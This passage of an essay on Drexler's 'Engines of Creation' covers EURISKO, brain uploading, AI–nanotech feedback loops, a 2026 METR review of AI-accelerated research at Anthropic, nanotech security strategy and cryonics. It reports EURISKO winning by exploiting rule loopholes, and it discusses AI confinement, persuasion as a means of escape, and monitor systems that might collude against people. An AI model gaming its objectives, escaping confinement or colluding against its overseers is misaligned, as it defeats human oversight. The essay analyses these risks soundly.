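Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent. He reviewed its results after every twelve hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that EURISKO had come up with all the unusual designs, and that neither of them could have won alone. The wins are therefore good evidence that an engineer and a program can work well together, but much weaker evidence that a program can do an engineer's work by itself.

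EURISKO's fleets won partly by exploiting loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat admitted that most of its discoveries were loopholes of this kind, with little application to real ships. This is a problem for design-ahead, because a program designing molecular machines that nobody can yet build can test them only in simulation, and it could exploit the simulation's mistakes in the same way.

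### Copying a brain without understanding it

Perhaps people are not clever enough to work out how thinking works. Drexler replied that they might not have to. Biologists were learning how nerve cells respond to signals, and engineers could build small devices that respond in the same way and connect them in the pattern of a real brain. If the copy were close enough it would think, even if nobody could explain how. (Other futurists of the time proposed the same kind of copying, now called uploading, as a way for a person to survive.)

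The argument replaces the problem of understanding the brain with the problem of measuring it. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells and many trillions of connections, and anyone copying it would need to know where each connection goes, how strong it is, and how it changes with experience. In 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells. That diagram shows which cells connect, but leaves out most of what a working copy would need. Drexler expected molecular machines to supply better instruments, so this fallback depended on nanotechnology already having made a good deal of progress.

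### An engineer's year in ten seconds

A copied brain would not have to run at a brain's speed. Drexler's estimate of how fast it could go has four steps:

1. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second. Electrical signals in a wire travel at around 100 million, which is a million times faster.
2. A brain uses about 15 watts. If the machine sends a million times as many signals a second, at the same energy for each, it draws 15 megawatts.
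3. With parts smaller than nerve cells, the machine would fit into a coffee mug, attached to a large power supply and cooling system.
4. An engineer who works eight hours every day of the year works for 365 × 8 × 3,600 = 10,512,000 seconds. A machine a million times faster does the same work in 10.5 seconds.

Drexler's arithmetic is right, though it counts weekends as working days. With 250 working days a year, the answer would be 7.2 seconds. Fifteen megawatts for 10.5 seconds is about 44 kilowatt-hours, so a year of engineering would use a few dollars' worth of electricity.

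Cooling the machine would be difficult. To carry off 15 megawatts, water that warms by 50 degrees would have to flow at about 70 litres a second through a mug-sized object that holds about a third of a litre. But the argument does not depend on the machine being that small. At a thousandth of the speed, it would need only 15 kilowatts, and the engineer's year would take just under three hours.

The energy used for each signal matters more, because fast switching usually takes more energy than slow switching. The brain uses very roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each signal between cells, millions of times the physical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Physics therefore allows signals that use far less energy, but that does not mean engineers know how to produce them.

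The result depends most on an assumption about engineering, that thinking is all that takes time. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster, a millionfold increase in the speed of thought multiplies the speed of the whole job by only

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/1,000,000).

Suppose an engineer spends 1 per cent of the year waiting for parts or test results, and a machine can't shorten the wait. The job then goes only about 100 times faster, and a year's work takes 29 hours instead of ten seconds. If waiting takes up 10 per cent of the year, the work takes twelve days of continuous running. Drexler's case is strongest where designers already know the physics and can calculate instead of testing. Small machines also move quickly, so experiments on molecules might not take long. The case is weakest where designers have to discover something new about the world, which includes most of what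 the chemists disputed about assemblers.

The other assumption is that the copy would work. Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept the point about speed, because any program that can do an engineer's work will do it faster on a faster computer.

### The loop between AI and assemblers

Drexler thought artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology would speed each other up. Better design software would help people build the first assembler. Assemblers would then build smaller, faster computers, which would run the design software faster and lead to better assemblers and computers. He predicted a "great upward leap" in technology, followed by a plateau set by natural law, because no amount of intelligence can make signals travel faster than light or make chemical bonds stronger.

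I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has no such plateau, and it depends only on design, with each machine inventing a cleverer one. Drexler's loop also depends on manufacturing, so it needs two technologies instead of one. But software that does ordinary engineering very quickly would be enough to start it, even if no machine surpassed people at everything.

Both versions depend on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose the first generation of machines takes a year to develop, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before and designs the next. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the development times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which total less than two years however many generations there are. If each generation instead takes *r* times as much work as the last, each step takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is less than 2, keeps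 a steady pace if it equals 2 and slows down if it is greater. Neither Good nor Drexler had a way to measure *r*. Drexler's plateau implies that *r* must eventually become very large.

Drexler was more cautious about AI than about assemblers. He argued that assemblers follow from physics scientists already understand, whereas no comparable theory of intelligence existed, and he thought genuine artificial intelligence could not be firmly predicted. He was more confident about automated engineering, because it could develop step by step from software people already used. His claim about the ten-second year therefore concerns what physics allows, not when it will happen.

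### Where capable AI came from

EURISKO's approach stalled, and Lenat's 1983 paper already shows signs of this. In about 500 hours on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts, some 200 of which Lenat found interesting, but it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also stored the program's control code in a form that it could change, but whenever it did so, it introduced bugs. He concluded that a random change to a large program nearly always breaks something.

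EURISKO did make one small improvement to software. It found that it could speed up a standard operation in its programming language by running a quicker check first. This exposed a flaw that the language's maintainers then fixed. The improvement was very modest compared with the self-improvement that futurists later imagined.

Four years later Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, looked back on the excitement over AM and remarked that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure, despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and what its limits were. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a large collection of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand.

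The AI systems that eventually became capable were neural networks, which Good had thought a likely approach. Engineers train them on huge amounts of text and other data, and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, rather than writing rules for them or copying a particular brain. Drexler was right that people could build a thinking machine without understanding thought, but he expected them to do it by copying the brain's circuits. Almost nobody in 1986 expected it to come from training a network to predict the next word.

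The machines also did not need assemblers, since they run on silicon chips made by the top-down methods that Drexler expected to reach a limit. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* went further than Drexler had. Freitas and Merkle concluded that people could probably build useful replicators long before they built an AI, because they estimated that the description of a replicator would take up far less memory than a human-level mind. The comparison of sizes may well be right, but it was a poor guide to which would come first. Programmers can copy and test software at almost no cost, and they already had a great deal of human writing to train it on, while builders of replicators had nothing similar to start from.

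Drexler was also mostly wrong about which of the two kinds of AI would come first. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the sequence there. From 2023 to 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Then came coding agents that could edit whole files, and then agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The general systems could hold a conversation before they were much use as engineers, and the engineering ability grew out of the same models. They learned social skill easily because their training text was full of people talking to one another.

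Drexler was closer to right if technical AI includes ordinary design software. Looking back on the book some twenty years later, a writer for the Foresight Institute noted that nobody could design a modern microprocessor with pencil and paper, and that people had stopped calling the software AI. In the 1990s this writer had built a program that designed processors from a description of the instructions they should carry out. That kind of automation did come first, as Drexler said, but it works on narrow problems and does not improve itself.

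Drexler's reason for expecting engineering ability to come first has held up better than the prediction. He reasoned that a computer can try many answers to a problem and keep the ones that pass a test. Developers now train models this way, and coding and mathematics are among the subjects where it works best.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 researchers could for the first time look closely at whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

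METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, has as its main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

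METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

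The size of the effect is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

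Benchmark scores can also start rising faster for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore produce a jump of about the same size, whoever thought of it, so METR's evidence on how Anthropic's researchers work matters as much as the scores.

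Some of that evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. By the formula for Drexler's engineer, if staff really did most tasks twelve times faster but the company as a whole moved only twice as fast, about 45 per cent of the work that sets its pace would have seen no speed-up.

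Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine.

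People are still part of this loop, much as Lenat was with EURISKO. METR's interviewees said the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers and much less from AI working alone, although there were signs that this would soon change. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

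How far the loop can go depends on *r*, the rate at which the work gets harder. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the report to mean that fully automated self-improvement might be less than a year away, based on what he called a naive extrapolation. METR was more cautious, saying it was not confident in its latest view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as it saw more data.

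## How did Drexler propose to survive these technologies?

If AI and assemblers sped up each other's development, somebody would gain enormous power very quickly, and Drexler did not expect that to end well on its own. Chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation* describe the dangers and a plan for surviving them. In this plan, the democracies would develop the technology first, keep it contained, and use their lead to build a defence against everyone who developed it later.

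### What could go wrong

The book became famous for its warning about gray goo. Drexler wrote that artificial plants no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days. Robert Freitas took up the problem in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), and preferred the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. The strategic problem is how little a replicator would need. A nuclear arsenal takes rare isotopes and large facilities that inspectors can find, but a replicator could start as a speck made of common elements.

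Drexler worried that thinking machines could do harm even if they stayed under control. If they did every job better and more cheaply than people, they could displace people much as a fitter species displaces another. He also worried about governments. Even tyrants have had a reason to keep their subjects alive, because they needed them to work and fight. A state with assemblers and AI would not need them for either, and he thought totalitarian states in that position "might well discard most of the population".

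Drexler considered accidents the easiest of these dangers to prevent. Engineers could build replicators that stop after a fixed number of copies, or that need an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also leave out the ability to evolve. Living things inherit this ability from ancestors that evolved, but most computer programs lack it.

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, *Engines of Creation* was the first work to discuss such safeguards for molecular replicators. Members of Drexler's institute and others carried them over into the Foresight Guidelines, which they drew up in 1999 and 2000. Under one rule, designers should encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that provided for a study of self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology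 in developing AI, but the final law provided only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

The Guidelines do little about people who mean harm. An article in The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, written for the Foresight community after the attacks of 11 September 2001, called the Guidelines an excellent start but said that they mainly addressed accidents and that deliberate abuse was harder to prevent.

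Drexler himself came to write that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing with one another. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the runaway replicator an "obsolete distraction", since nobody would have a commercial reason to build one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that a replicator loose in nature would also need to combine five abilities in one tiny package: moving about, protecting itself, carrying its own instructions, digesting whatever it found and building copies. An engineer is unlikely to do all that by mistake.

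### Why he thought bans would fail

Drexler considered the ways of stopping the development of these technologies and rejected each. If individual researchers held back, he argued, others would carry on. If one country banned the work, the lead would pass to a country where the public has no say. He granted that giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally made some sense, since they can be used to destroy a nation but not to rule it, and an unarmed people could still resist an occupier. But he thought resistance would be useless against an aggressor with replicators and AI.

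A worldwide treaty looked more promising, but Drexler saw two obstacles. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line, and people would want the profits and cures that each step brought. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines and intangible software. The remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then watch the whole world forever and resist using the technology itself. Drexler concluded that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and he considered this about as dangerous as the technologies it was meant to stop.

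The argument about inspection is strongest once the technology is cheap. A first assembler would probably take a large team many years to build, and inspectors could find such a team much more easily than something the size of a speck. The same is true of AI so far, because training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips in very large buildings. A treaty might therefore hold for longer than Drexler allowed, though not for ever if the cost keeps falling. Drexler did see some use for opposition, because he thought activists could win "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular dangers until people were ready for them.

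### The leading force

If nobody can stop the technology, it matters a great deal who gets it first. Drexler called the first to get it the "leading force", and in 1986 he thought the democracies together already held that position because they led in software and biotechnology. He suggested three ways for the leading force to share the benefits of assemblers without giving anyone the means to build weapons.

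Drexler proposed giving the public limited assemblers. These would make only the products programmed into them, such as houses, computers or toothbrushes, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Cheap goods would weaken the moral case for releasing unrestricted machines, and give other countries less reason to steal the technology or develop their own.

Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler proposed sealed laboratories for them. Each would be about the size of a thumb and plug into a computer. Its working space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors would surround the space, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge hot enough to destroy everything inside. Only information could leave, so a hobbyist could safely build even a voracious replicator. Limited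 assemblers could make the useful designs for everyone after a public safety review, giving people a pause between invention and release that few technologies have had.

Drexler also wanted the leading force to "burn the bridge" behind it by destroying the records of how it made its first assemblers. The early protein machines would soon be obsolete, so losing the designs would slow imitators without slowing the leader. He called this only a delaying tactic. It might not delay anyone for long, because his proposed route relies on protein chemistry research that scientists publish openly.

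Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Kantrowitz (1989), a Dartmouth College professor writing for the Foresight Institute, argued for openness as the best weapon of a democracy, a phrase he took from the physicist Niels Bohr. Drexler wanted the institutions in charge to be as open as their mission allowed, but outsiders can hardly check a project that has destroyed its records.

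### Active shields

All these measures gain time, and the plan depends on how the leading force uses it. Drexler expected dangerous replicators to come before any defence against them because they would be simpler, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. An attacker needs only one design that works, while a defence has to cope with everything an intelligent enemy might build. Walls would not be enough, since someone would eventually find a way through.

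Drexler proposed an active shield, a population of machines that would patrol the world as white blood cells patrol the body and destroy dangerous replicators. He suggested developing it through a contest modelled on the war games played by Lenat's program EURISKO. Engineers, hackers, biologists and automated design systems would pit replicators against defences inside sealed laboratories of various sizes. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. Unlike EURISKO's war games, the contest would use physical machines, so nobody could win by exploiting a mistake in a simulation.

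The leading force would use fast automated engineering to get ahead of the attackers. If its machines worked a million times faster than people, they would do a million years' worth of engineering in one year. Drexler thought this might be enough to explore the limits of what physics allows, and so to build a shield against every possible threat.

This calculation has the same weakness as his ten-second engineering year. If even 1 per cent of the work could not be sped up, the million years would shrink to about a hundred. Shield-building probably has an unusually large share of slow work, because the shield must not harm forests, oceans or human bodies, and damage to living things can take time to appear. A hundred years of engineering would still be an enormous lead over a rival working at human speed. But a rival that also had fast machines would have the easier task, since it would only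 need to find one attack that gets through.

Drexler's evidence that a shield was possible came from nature and history. Cells fight off viruses, bodies fight off bacteria, and police and armies hold off criminals and invaders. He pointed out that defenders usually have the advantages of home ground, such as stockpiles, allies and local knowledge, but he admitted that failures had been common. A species can recover after many of its members die because their immune systems failed, and the species that lost their arms races are extinct, so they are missing from the examples. If a shield for the whole biosphere failed, there would be no other population to recover, so it would have to work the first time it met a really bad replicator.

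### Getting there without a war

In 1986 any such project had to take the Soviet Union into account. Drexler ruled out a secret crash programme because it would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret. Soviet intelligence would find out, assume the worst, and perhaps advise an attack while there was still time. He also rejected relying on a balance of power. A country could lag by several years in ordinary weapons and stay roughly equal, but with swift replicators "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

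Drexler argued that sharing the technology would be easier than it sounded. Under arms control each side tries to hinder the other, whereas engineers on a joint project work towards the same goal and have a common language in mathematics and diagrams. The United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would in any case require as much contact as the closest cooperation, because each side's experts would have to live in the other's laboratories. But equal shares would not make the two sides safe, because they would be like two gunmen with their weapons drawn, where whoever shoots first wins.

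The remaining option was for the democracies to keep a lead comfortable enough that they would not panic, while looking as harmless as possible. They would set up stable institutions whose aims were hard to change, and invite the Soviets to take part. Drexler thought that even if the Soviets refused, the invitation would offer some reassurance.

Drexler illustrated the idea with missile defence, which was controversial at the time because of President Reagan's plans for weapons in space. A system in orbit that a general can aim is also useful for attack. Drexler imagined an automatic system that would protect both sides, as a mountain range does, by firing only at mass launches of missiles, whichever side launched them. Foreign inspectors would have examined it during construction.

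Chapters 11 and 12 are hard to reconcile. In Chapter 11, Drexler expects the leading force to use its strength, if necessary, to keep any opponent from catching up. In Chapter 12, he wants it to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. But a government forbidden to build assemblers in its own laboratories would lose some of that control, and would probably recognize the loss.

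### Gubrud's objection

The most thorough criticism of the strategy came from within Drexler's circle. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Foresight Institute's 1997 conference, Gubrud (1997) accepted that assemblers were probably feasible but argued that no country would get far enough ahead to do what Drexler wanted. The underlying research was going on all over the world, and reaching the goal a few years early would cost far more than reaching it on time, so even countries that could not afford a crash programme would arrive soon after the leader. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack for a while, and Gubrud doubted that politicians in a democracy would start an unprovoked war to keep their lead.

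He therefore expected several powers to have the technology at about the same time, and thought this would be less stable than the Cold War.

The arms race would be unstable because the factories would copy themselves. If they double in number every fifteen minutes, a country that starts building an hour after its rival is four doublings behind and faces an opponent sixteen times as strong. It can catch up only when the rival runs short of raw material, so no government could safely wait.

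A crisis would be unstable because enormous numbers of the two sides' weapons would mingle at very short range in the oceans and in orbit. Whoever struck everywhere at once would gain an advantage, since the victim's warnings could travel no faster than light, and each side would know this about the other. Gubrud added that advanced AI alone could produce a similar situation, because a fully automated arms industry can also build more of itself, though more slowly.

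Trade would also do less to keep the peace, because a country that could make everything at home would have less to lose from a quarrel. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, made the same argument in 2005.

Gubrud's doubling argument partly supports Drexler's plan. If an hour's delay puts a country behind by a factor of sixteen, a lead of a year or two is enormous, and Gubrud conceded that a country with a sufficient lead could disarm its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. Drexler could also say that his leading force would use its lead to build shields rather than to conquer. It is less clear that the force would behave as the plan requires, since it must be ruthless enough to keep rivals from catching up but restrained enough for them to trust it with a weapon they cannot match. Drexler was aware of the danger of a race.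 Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* that he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe and America chase it, and strategists come away shaken from their nanotechnology war games.

Gubrud proposed an integrated system of international security, in which states would accept close inspection and stop using threats to settle disputes. Drexler's objection was that nobody can inspect for microscopic machines. Gubrud replied, in effect, that inspectors would not have to, because the greatest threat was a sudden buildup of weapons, and countries that admitted monitors could show that they were not preparing one. This is a good answer where the danger comes from governments, but it does not help against one person with one replicator, which is the case that active shields were meant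 for.

### Who checks the leader

Drexler knew that his plan would concentrate more power than anyone had ever held. He relied on the rule of law and the ordinary institutions of liberal democracy, including courts and a free press, and thought that democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil. He offered the Moon landings, and the fact that nobody had launched or detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, as evidence that fallible people can form competent institutions.

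Drexler's own Foresight Institute later interpreted the nuclear record quite differently. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false report of incoming American missiles in 1983, and how Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve a nuclear launch from a submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It attributes humanity's survival so far to a few individuals and blind luck. On that reading, the good record is weak evidence of how institutions would handle something faster and easier to hide.

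A deeper problem comes from Drexler's own list of dangers. Voters, courts and newspapers can restrain a government partly because it needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who may refuse to cooperate. A leading force with assemblers and AI would need them much less, so these restraints would weaken just as it gained that power. *Molecular Manufacturing*, a Dartmouth essay on the ethics of the field, reports that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix feared the first country with the technology might suppress development elsewhere by threatening military force.

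The Foresight Institute tried to keep the shield without relying on a single leader. Many parties would run parts of the shield and watch one another, and if one part attacked, the rest would combine to stop it. Monitoring would use encryption, so the system would reveal information about people only when it detected something on an agreed list of dangers. This design reduces the need to trust any one party, but it brings back Gubrud's problem, because whoever could deploy a shield first might do so alone, and the others might strike to prevent it. The institute admitted that it had "no simple answer" to this, and feared that a shield might itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

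### Later counterparts in AI strategy

Several ideas in these chapters look familiar to anyone who follows debates about AI, but the evidence of influence varies a good deal.

The evidence of Drexler's influence is strongest for *differential technological development*, the policy of trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002). His main example is nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He cites *Engines of Creation* for the active shield and Gubrud for the arms race, thanks Gubrud among others, and presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. Drexler had already argued for delaying particular threats until shields were ready. The general rule seems to be Bostrom's own, and he applied it more widely, for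 instance to vaccines and biological weapons. He also put superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening.

Bostrom was more blunt than Drexler about using force. He imagined a scenario in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and no defence is near. He argued that responsible states should then agree on strict controls, press other states to join, and, as a last resort, attack those that refuse.

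In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to let its holder take control of the world, which is the kind of lead Drexler's leading force has. Bostrom knew *Engines of Creation* well by 2002, so it probably had some influence on him, but he may have got this concept elsewhere. Strategists had worried about decisive leads since the first atomic bombs. Drexler's plan gives the lead to a group of people, whom laws and institutions might restrain, whereas in Bostrom's account the AI itself may hold it, so whether the leader can be trusted depends on the AI's goals.

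Drexler's sealed laboratory resembles proposals to *confine* an AI so that it can answer questions but not act on the outside world. The AI proposals seem more likely to have come from computer science, where researchers had been working on how to confine untrusted programs since the early 1970s. Drexler's laboratory is safe because it lets out only information, not objects. Confining a clever AI is harder because the information itself is dangerous, since it may contain harmful instructions or persuade somebody to let the AI out.

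Drexler reasoned that AI systems can control other AI systems, since institutions can control institutions. Developers now do something like this when they use some AI systems to monitor others. Drexler thought it helped that attackers and defenders would be similar, because neither would then have an obvious advantage. But similarity could also hurt, because two AI systems with the same training may share blind spots or find it easy to cooperate against the people relying on them.

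The link runs partly through Drexler himself, who later became a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes his approach to AI risk, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems do the work that others imagine a single superintelligent agent doing. This shows continuity in his own thinking, but not that the engineers who build today's monitoring systems got the idea of checking one fallible system with another from his 1986 book, since that is an old practice in engineering.

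## What did other writers of the 1980s expect to become of human beings?

Drexler's plan was meant to bring people into a future where they would still be human, but healthier and much longer-lived. Other futurists of the decade expected more to change. The writer FM-2030 thought some people were already turning into something else. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought minds would move into machines and our artificial descendants would take over. Vernor Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence would make the future impossible to foresee.

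### Drexler's repaired people

Doctors can only help tissue to heal itself, whereas Drexler's cell repair machines would mend it directly. In Chapters 7 to 9 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler found a natural example of each task they would perform. White blood cells move through tissue, and viruses get inside cells. Antibodies recognise molecules by touch, digestive enzymes take them apart, and dividing cells build every molecule they need. A computer a thousandth of a millimetre wide would direct the work in each cell. Mammalian cells build whole new cells within hours, so he allowed days or weeks for the most extensive repairs.

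He calculated how accurately a machine could repair three cells so badly damaged that each had one wrong letter in every million of its DNA. The machine would compare the three copies and correct any letter that differed from the other two. This would fail only where two copies were wrong in the same place, at roughly one position in a million million. A human genome has about three billion letters, so nearly every repaired genome would be free of mistakes. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Cells descended from one damaged parent share its errors, so the machine would have to compare cells that are only distantly related.

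On this view, ageing is damage like any other. Natural selection does little to prevent it, because most animals in the wild die of something else first. Drexler also answered the worry that long-lived people would overrun the planet, arguing that exponential growth exhausts any finite supply whether or not people die young. He could have added that if nobody died but each couple had only two children, the population would grow by about one generation every thirty years, which is linear rather than exponential growth.

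Repair machines could not recover lost information. They could grow a new kidney from the patient's own cells, but memories exist only in the structure of one brain. Where a stroke has destroyed that structure, Drexler thought restoring the memories would be as hopeless as restoring a tapestry from its ashes. By the same reasoning, a patient whose heart has stopped might still be saved if the brain's structure survives. He proposed preserving it with two techniques that biologists already used. Glutaraldehyde, a chemical that ties neighbouring proteins together, would hold the cells' structures in place. Protective fluids would then replace much of the water in the cells, so that they would turn to glass instead of ice when cooled. Decades later, machines would clear out the glassy fluid molecule by molecule, hold the cell's parts on a temporary scaffold, warm the body, make repairs and restart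 the heart.

Drexler asked scientists at MIT the central questions. Gene Brown, who chaired the biology department, agreed that molecular machines might one day separate and repair proteins tied together in this way. The neuroanatomist Walle Nauta agreed that long-term memories affect the number and distribution of proteins in nerve cells. Drexler did not mention the medical purpose in either conversation, to avoid prejudice. This was a fair way to get honest answers, but it means that neither man endorsed cryonics.

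The preservation half of the proposal has since gained support. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy combined glutaraldehyde with cooling to a glassy state, and their method won prizes for preserving the fine wiring of a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Revival depends on machines that nobody has built, and nobody has revived a cryonics patient.

### FM-2030's transitional humans

FM-2030 was born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary in 1930 and chose his new name partly because he hoped to reach his hundredth birthday. He taught future studies at the New School in New York in the 1960s. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, whose technology, values and way of life form a link to future posthumans. The signs of transition he listed included artificial body parts, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, androgyny, test-tube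 conception, lack of religious belief and rejection of traditional family values.

Nick Bostrom later objected that FM-2030 never explained why rejecting family values, having a nose job and spending a lot of time on aeroplanes should bring anyone closer to being posthuman. The objection is sound, because although an artificial heart valve at least replaces part of the body, an atheist who flies every week has the same kind of brain and much the same lifespan as anyone else. The list describes the sort of person who might welcome a posthuman future rather than someone already halfway to being posthuman.

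FM-2030 died of cancer in 2000, thirty years short of his goal, and the cryonics organisation Alcor has kept him in cold storage since.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that genes once carried almost everything one generation passed to the next. People now also pass on culture, which changes far faster but has always needed human bodies to carry it. Moravec expected that need to end once robots could build, maintain and improve themselves. Our DNA would then "find itself out of a job", he wrote, and he imagined the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change".

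He did not want to be left behind himself. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, complained that a long life would be rather pointless if people spent it listening to their machines explain discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not solve this, because improved people would still think with slow neurons and would only be second-rate robots. Moving a human brain into a robot body would leave its intelligence as limited as before. So he proposed getting the mind out of the brain, by surgery on a patient who stays awake:

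1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top layer and record the signals passing among its nerve cells.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer, runs it on a computer beside the bed, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the real tissue.
3. The patient gets a button. While it is pressed, the program's signals replace those of the tissue, and the patient should notice no difference.
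4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer has any effect.
5. The hand sinks a little deeper and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The body dies, and the computer is connected to a new one.

An earlier version of the story has the surgeon work on clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain contains about 860 million such clumps, so at one a second the operation would take 27 years unless the surgeon treated a great many at once.

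Pressing the button could not show whether the copy was conscious. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will say that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks away during such an operation while the voice goes on reporting that all is well. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that somebody in the middle of the process would then have faint experiences while sincerely describing vivid ones, with no fault in their reasoning, and he found this hard to believe. His argument makes it more plausible that the copy would be conscious.

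Moravec expected people to speed themselves up a thousandfold after the transfer, so that a month would feel like more than eighty years. They would then have to edit themselves to get bored less easily. They could make copies of themselves in case of accidents, send themselves between planets by laser, and merge their memories with those of their copies or of other people. In the long run, he thought, each person would remember mostly other people's experiences, even though his proposal began with the wish to take part in the future personally.

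### Does the person survive, or only a copy?

Some people accept that such a machine could work but would still refuse the operation, because they think it would kill them and leave somebody else with their memories. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called this view *body identity*, the idea that a person is a particular piece of living matter. He defended *pattern identity*, the idea that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and survives wherever that process continues.

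His test case was a matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, where a machine builds a duplicate from local atoms. A believer in body identity must call this an execution. A believer in pattern identity can call it a journey. But if two receivers pick up the signal, say in Paris and Rome, pattern identity runs into trouble:

1. The person in Paris has the traveller's pattern, and so is the traveller.
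2. The person in Rome has it too, and so is also the traveller.
3. If both are the traveller, they are the same person as each other.
4. But one of them can die while the other lives, so they are two people.

Bernard Williams had made a similar argument in the 1950s about two brothers who both seem to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. He concluded that having the right memories cannot be enough to make somebody the same person.

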